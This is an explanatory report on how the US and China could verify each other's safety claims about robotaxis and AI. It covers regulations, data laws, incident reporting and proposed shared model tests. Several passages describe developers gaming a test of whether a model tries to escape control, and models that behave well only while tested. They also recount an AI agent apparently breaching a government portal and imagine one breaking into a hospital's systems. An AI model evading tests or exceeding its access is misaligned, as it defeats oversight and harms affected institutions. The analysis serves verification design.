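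On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body that writes technical rules for cars, adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The draft had taken about ten years, according to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*. China, Germany and the United States co-chaired an earlier working group on what an automated driving system must be able to do. American and Chinese officials were therefore cooperating on self-driving car safety well before their governments held any talks on AI.

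GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposal, lists four duties for manufacturers:

- Run a safety management system, which means set procedures for finding and dealing with dangers.
- Test the driving system in simulation, on a track and on real roads.
- Write a safety case showing that the system can do the whole driving task safely.
- Monitor the cars after launch and report problems.

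The regulation does not set a single pass mark, such as a maximum crash rate. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), one of the regulation's aims is to strengthen trust among governments, industry and the public.

The forum adopted the rules in two versions, each under a different agreement. Members of the 1958 agreement recognise each other's vehicle approvals, but neither the United States nor China has joined it. Both countries have joined the 1998 agreement, which requires a country that votes for a regulation to consider adopting it at home but allows it to decide against doing so.

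At least one country was already basing its own rules on the UN draft in early 2026, according to session reports reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs. China's mandatory standard, published six weeks after the UN vote, requires evidence very similar to that required by the UN text. The United States has no equivalent yet, though NHTSA could use the UN text when it writes its first performance standards.

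Even if both countries adopted the regulation in full, neither would automatically see the other's evidence. Baidu would give its safety case to MIIT, and NHTSA would have no right to read it.

### Why the evidence stays at home

Americans learned about Pony.ai's software fault because the company was testing in California. They are losing that source of information because of a January 2025 US Commerce Department rule. Starting with the 2027 model year, carmakers may not sell connected passenger cars in the United States with Chinese or Russian software for automated driving or for connecting to outside networks. The ban extends to hardware starting with the 2030 model year. The rule makes it very hard for a Chinese robotaxi company to return to American roads, where it would have to file public crash reports.

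The department reasonably feared that a hostile government could use the software to collect data about Americans or disable their cars. The Wuhan stoppage, though apparently an accident, gives some idea of how disabling a hundred cars at once would affect a city. But the rule also means outsiders lose one of the few places where they could see how Chinese companies behave under a regulator that publishes its findings.

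Since October 2021, China has required companies to store "important" car data in the country and pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. Important data includes video of the car's surroundings that shows faces or number plates, and data on traffic around military sites and government offices. Foreign companies must also have a licensed Chinese partner to make the detailed maps that most robotaxis need.

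China's Data Security Law of 2021 also bars companies from giving data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency without the Chinese government's approval. If an Apollo Go car injured an American tourist in Shenzhen, Baidu could not send the car's recordings to investigators in Washington without that approval.

Since April 2025, a US Justice Department rule has also restricted transfers to China of large amounts of sensitive data about Americans, including their precise locations. Neither country's rules appear to prohibit sharing totals, such as how many cars stopped and for how long, so checks that use totals would face fewer legal obstacles than checks that need recordings.

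### Three ways to check a claim

| Method | What each side must reveal | How it could cheat | What might expose the cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public incident data | All incidents above a set threshold, and distance driven | Leave cases out or define them narrowly | Police records, hospitals and bystanders' videos |
| Confidential sharing among companies | Causes and near misses, to rivals only | Report trivial cases and learn from everyone else's serious ones | Visits by engineers from other companies |
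| Inspection or testing by an outside body | Logs, software and test results, to inspectors | Present a specially prepared car or model | Random samples and unannounced visits |

Public data is the easiest to check because anyone can compare it with other sources. Suppose China published a list of robotaxi stoppages but left out one in ten. American researchers could collect bystanders' videos of stoppages and check whether each stoppage is on the list. If the videos are a fair sample, each has a 10% chance of showing an unlisted stoppage, and the chance that *k* videos reveal at least one is 1 − 0.9^*k*. With 29 videos, that is about 95%.

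The videos have to come from someone other than the operator, since a company that hides a stoppage will also leave it out of its own logs. Such videos tend to show busy streets, so an operator could omit a stoppage on a quiet road at night with less risk of being caught.

Governments that fear embarrassment would find it easier to share safety information confidentially than publicly. The operators of all the world's commercial nuclear power stations, including those in the United States and China, belong to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which companies set up in 1989 in response to Chernobyl. Members send each other reports of incidents, and teams of engineers from other companies inspect each station about every four years. The association keeps the teams' findings private. Ding, who describes a similar willingness to report privately in Chinese aviation, thinks this kind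 of sharing can work because it is private.

Safety reviews can have consequences even if the results stay private. In the United States, an industry association gives nuclear plants confidential grades, and owners of plants with poor grades pay more for insurance. Robotaxi operators also need insurance, so a similar arrangement might work for them.

But the nuclear association has not stopped its members from lying. In 2002, Tokyo Electric Power admitted that it had falsified inspection records for years, including some about cracks in its reactors, after an engineer who had worked for an American contractor told the Japanese regulator. Confidential sharing can spread lessons among companies that want to learn, but it gives a foreign government little reason to believe any particular company.

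An outside inspector could give each country more reason to believe the other's safety claims, but only if both trusted the inspector, and each would have grounds for suspicion. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. China would probably want a guarantee that nobody could use an inspection of Baidu's servers to spy.

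Third countries may offer a less sensitive way to do this. Apollo Go has tested in London, and Waymo has said it plans to offer rides there. If both apply for British permits, British officials with no stake in either company would assess them under rules that neither the US nor China wrote. They could keep both safety cases confidential and still publish which requirements each company met. Their findings would cover only the London fleets, but the driving software might be much the same as in Wuhan or San Francisco.

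### A shared report on a stopped fleet

Suppose the two governments agreed to send each other a short form whenever a robotaxi fleet stopped in traffic. The table shows how each government would probably handle each field, judging from how companies and officials behaved after the San Francisco and Wuhan stoppages.

| Field | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| City, date and time | Share | Share |
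| Cars on the road and cars that stopped | Share, perhaps weeks later | Withhold, or give a rough total |
| How long cars blocked traffic | Share in part | Withhold |
| Crashes and injuries | Share | Share |
| Delays to ambulances and fire engines | Share if a city has made them public | Withhold |
| Cause | Share if the company agrees | Withhold until the investigation ends, and perhaps afterwards |
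| Remote workers on duty and waiting times | Withhold | Withhold |
| Software version | Withhold | Withhold |
| Repair, and tests showing that it works | Describe the repair, withhold the tests | Withhold |
| Exact locations and video | Withhold | Withhold |

The American government would often leave a field blank because it didn't know the answer. NHTSA's order covers crashes but not stoppages, and Waymo gave its San Francisco figures to California's utilities regulator. Federal law also generally forbids officials to disclose a company's trade secrets, and these could include details of staffing and software. China's national ministries could get almost every answer from Wuhan's city government, so they would more often be choosing to leave a field blank.

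China would have a specific reason to be cautious. Because the NTSB released the China Eastern flight data, Chinese officials could expect a freedom of information request to make a stoppage report public too, unless the US government found legal grounds to withhold it.

The cause is the field most worth negotiating over, and a useful answer could be one sentence long. If Baidu's cars did stop because they lost contact with its servers, Baidu could write "The cars stopped in their lanes when the network connection failed" without revealing much about its software. Waymo's engineers could then cut the connection to one of their own cars on a test track and watch what it did. The test would show whether Waymo's car had the same weakness, though it wouldn't prove that Baidu had told the truth.

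### What the two governments have agreed on AI

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva in May 2024. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials complained about American restrictions (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, attributes the lack of progress partly to who attended. The United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted US chip export controls lifted.

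In Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a new round of talks on AI. The first meeting took place that September as part of the two countries' trade consultations, China's commerce ministry confirmed (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Discussing AI safety in the same meetings as tariffs makes the talks easier to schedule, but it also makes it easier for either government to give up safety commitments in exchange for trade concessions.

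After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements. The Chinese one refers to "AI incidents" and the American one to "SI incidents", because the Trump administration calls AI "super intelligence". Unlike NHTSA's crash-reporting order, the quoted passages don't define an incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

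The visit produced no major breakthroughs, but some experts considered steps like the new AI safety channel important because working groups can stop problems from escalating (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). Trump was also publicly rejecting new guardrails on AI that week (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

On 10 November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to use the talks to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in charge of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has come to publicly proposing that they compare safety tests.

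Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi's view that AI should always remain under human control but does not mention a military agreement.

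Such a promise would be extremely hard to check, because an officer who approves a computer's recommendation in half a second still counts as involved, and a foreign government could not see how long the officer took.

The governments had also planned another round of the AI dialogue for November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). By early December, official accounts had not made clear whether it had taken place. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

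### Where the two sides' documents agree

Before the talks resumed, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, including Ding, looked for subjects on which the talks might succeed. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), they compared 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. They read each document line by line in its original language, labelled 430 passages by the risk or policy each discussed, and judged whether the two countries' documents agreed.

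| Agreement | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias and others | Outside audits, licensing, model tests, adversarial testing and watermarks |
| Weak | Privacy | Disclosure of information, risk assessments, liability and pilot schemes, among others |

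The US and China agree more about what could go wrong than about what to do about it. Disclosure is among the areas where they agree least, which is consistent with what their robotaxi rules require. Model tests and outside audits look more promising, but even there the two countries can use the same terms with different aims.

For chemical weapons, for example, the test in the American documents is how much an AI model would help someone build one, compared with what they could find online. China's CAICT tested models on hazardous chemicals, but it originally listed the subject under "content security", alongside gambling and pornography. A model could pass that kind of test by refusing a question about nerve gas, while still having the knowledge to help someone who phrased the request differently. If the two governments exchanged only pass rates, each could misread the other's.

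The study's limits matter for today's talks. The researchers collected the documents in April 2024. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from the executive branch, many from an order by President Joe Biden that Trump has since revoked. The researchers also did not formally measure how often two readers would label a passage the same way. Their map of agreement is still useful for choosing subjects to discuss, but it shows what the two sides have written, and neither side always does what its documents say.

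### Shared tests and incident notices

Sheehan proposes that the two countries work on "AI safety in parallel". Each would make its own rules for its own reasons, and they would share approaches to testing AI for dangerous abilities, such as discovering new pathogens or evading human control. He doesn't expect either side to trust the other, but he thinks detailed conversations reveal whether officials have thought seriously about a risk, which is harder to fake than a promise.

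*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a similarly modest exchange about cybersecurity, weapons and unreliable systems. Each delegation would include both senior officials and technical experts, to avoid a repeat of the Geneva talks.

A shared test could go further and let each side check the other's results. Suppose both agree on 200 tasks that measure whether a model tries to escape its operator's control. A developer could cheat by training its model on the tasks, by testing a safer version than the one it sells, or by running the test ten times and reporting the best score. The two sides could make each trick harder:

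1. They keep half the tasks secret until the day of the test.
2. The developer first publishes a hash of the model, a short code calculated from its weights. Changing even one weight would change the code, so inspectors with access to the weights could later confirm which version the developer had tested.
3. An outside body runs the test once and reports the score, however bad it is.

None of this would catch a model that recognised the test and behaved well only while it lasted.

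Chinese claims would generally be easier to check than American ones, because researchers in California could repeat the test on any Chinese model with open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their best models secret and do not offer those models in China, so Chinese officials would have to rely on what the companies report. The opposite is true of robotaxis, where outsiders know much more about Waymo than about Apollo Go. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave access to American models out of the talks, which might make agreement easier but would also rule out China's most direct way to test American developers' claims.

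Incident notices require less access. If an American developer's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test, much as an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare portal, China might take this for an attack by the US government. A notice sent within three days could give the time of the intrusion, the network addresses the agent used and whether it had stopped, all of which the hospital could check against its own logs. Matching logs wouldn't show whether the intrusion was deliberate, so a government could still describe an attack as an accident, but it would have to reveal details of its operation to do so.

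A government can send the notice on time only if it learns of the incident in time. Australia's government learned of its breach months late, and California's law may not require a developer to report such a case. China's four-hour rule for serious cybersecurity incidents could make it easier for Beijing than for Washington to send prompt notice.

Agencies also need enough expertise to understand the information they exchange. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* warns that without agencies able to test models and act on the results, an agreement between leaders will produce "a channel rather than a process".

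### The case against sharing

Safety research can make AI more capable. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems using people's judgements of the systems' behaviour, partly as safety research. The technique later helped to turn language models into commercially successful chatbots. Safety tests can also reveal how to do dangerous things, since a thorough test on making pathogens needs an answer key that is close to a set of instructions.

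Sheehan accepts that testing for an ability can be close to building it. He proposes sharing techniques that improve safety much more than capability. If a method made models 25% safer and 2% more capable, he argues, the United States should probably want even its adversaries to use it. But nobody can reliably estimate those percentages beforehand, and the 2017 technique might have looked safe to share.

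In the early 1960s, American officials let the Soviet Union learn about the electronic locks on US nuclear weapons, hoping it would build its own. They could easily share the idea of a lock without revealing how the weapons worked. But many AI safety methods are part of the training process, so explaining them properly means explaining how to train a model.

Sceptics also fear that China could use safety talks to seek looser chip controls. The Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should refuse any deal that eases those controls in return for Chinese safety promises, and Sheehan would leave the talks if looser controls were all China wanted. He adds that a government that adopts safety measures as a reluctant concession is unlikely to carry them out well.

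China also has reason for suspicion. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former US officials have recommended the talks because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities, and Chinese officials can read that recommendation. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

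The worst precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972, then secretly expanded its weapons programme, and the treaty included no inspections that might have caught it. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found the explanation plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory on the day of the leak.

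The Soviet explanation survived for over a decade because outsiders had only the official account. The victims' locations and the wind direction were enough to disprove it. An agreement that only commits the United States and China to taking AI safety seriously would be open to the same abuse. Incident notices with times and network addresses would be much safer to rely on, because the receiving country can check them against its own records, and they reveal almost nothing about how to build a model.
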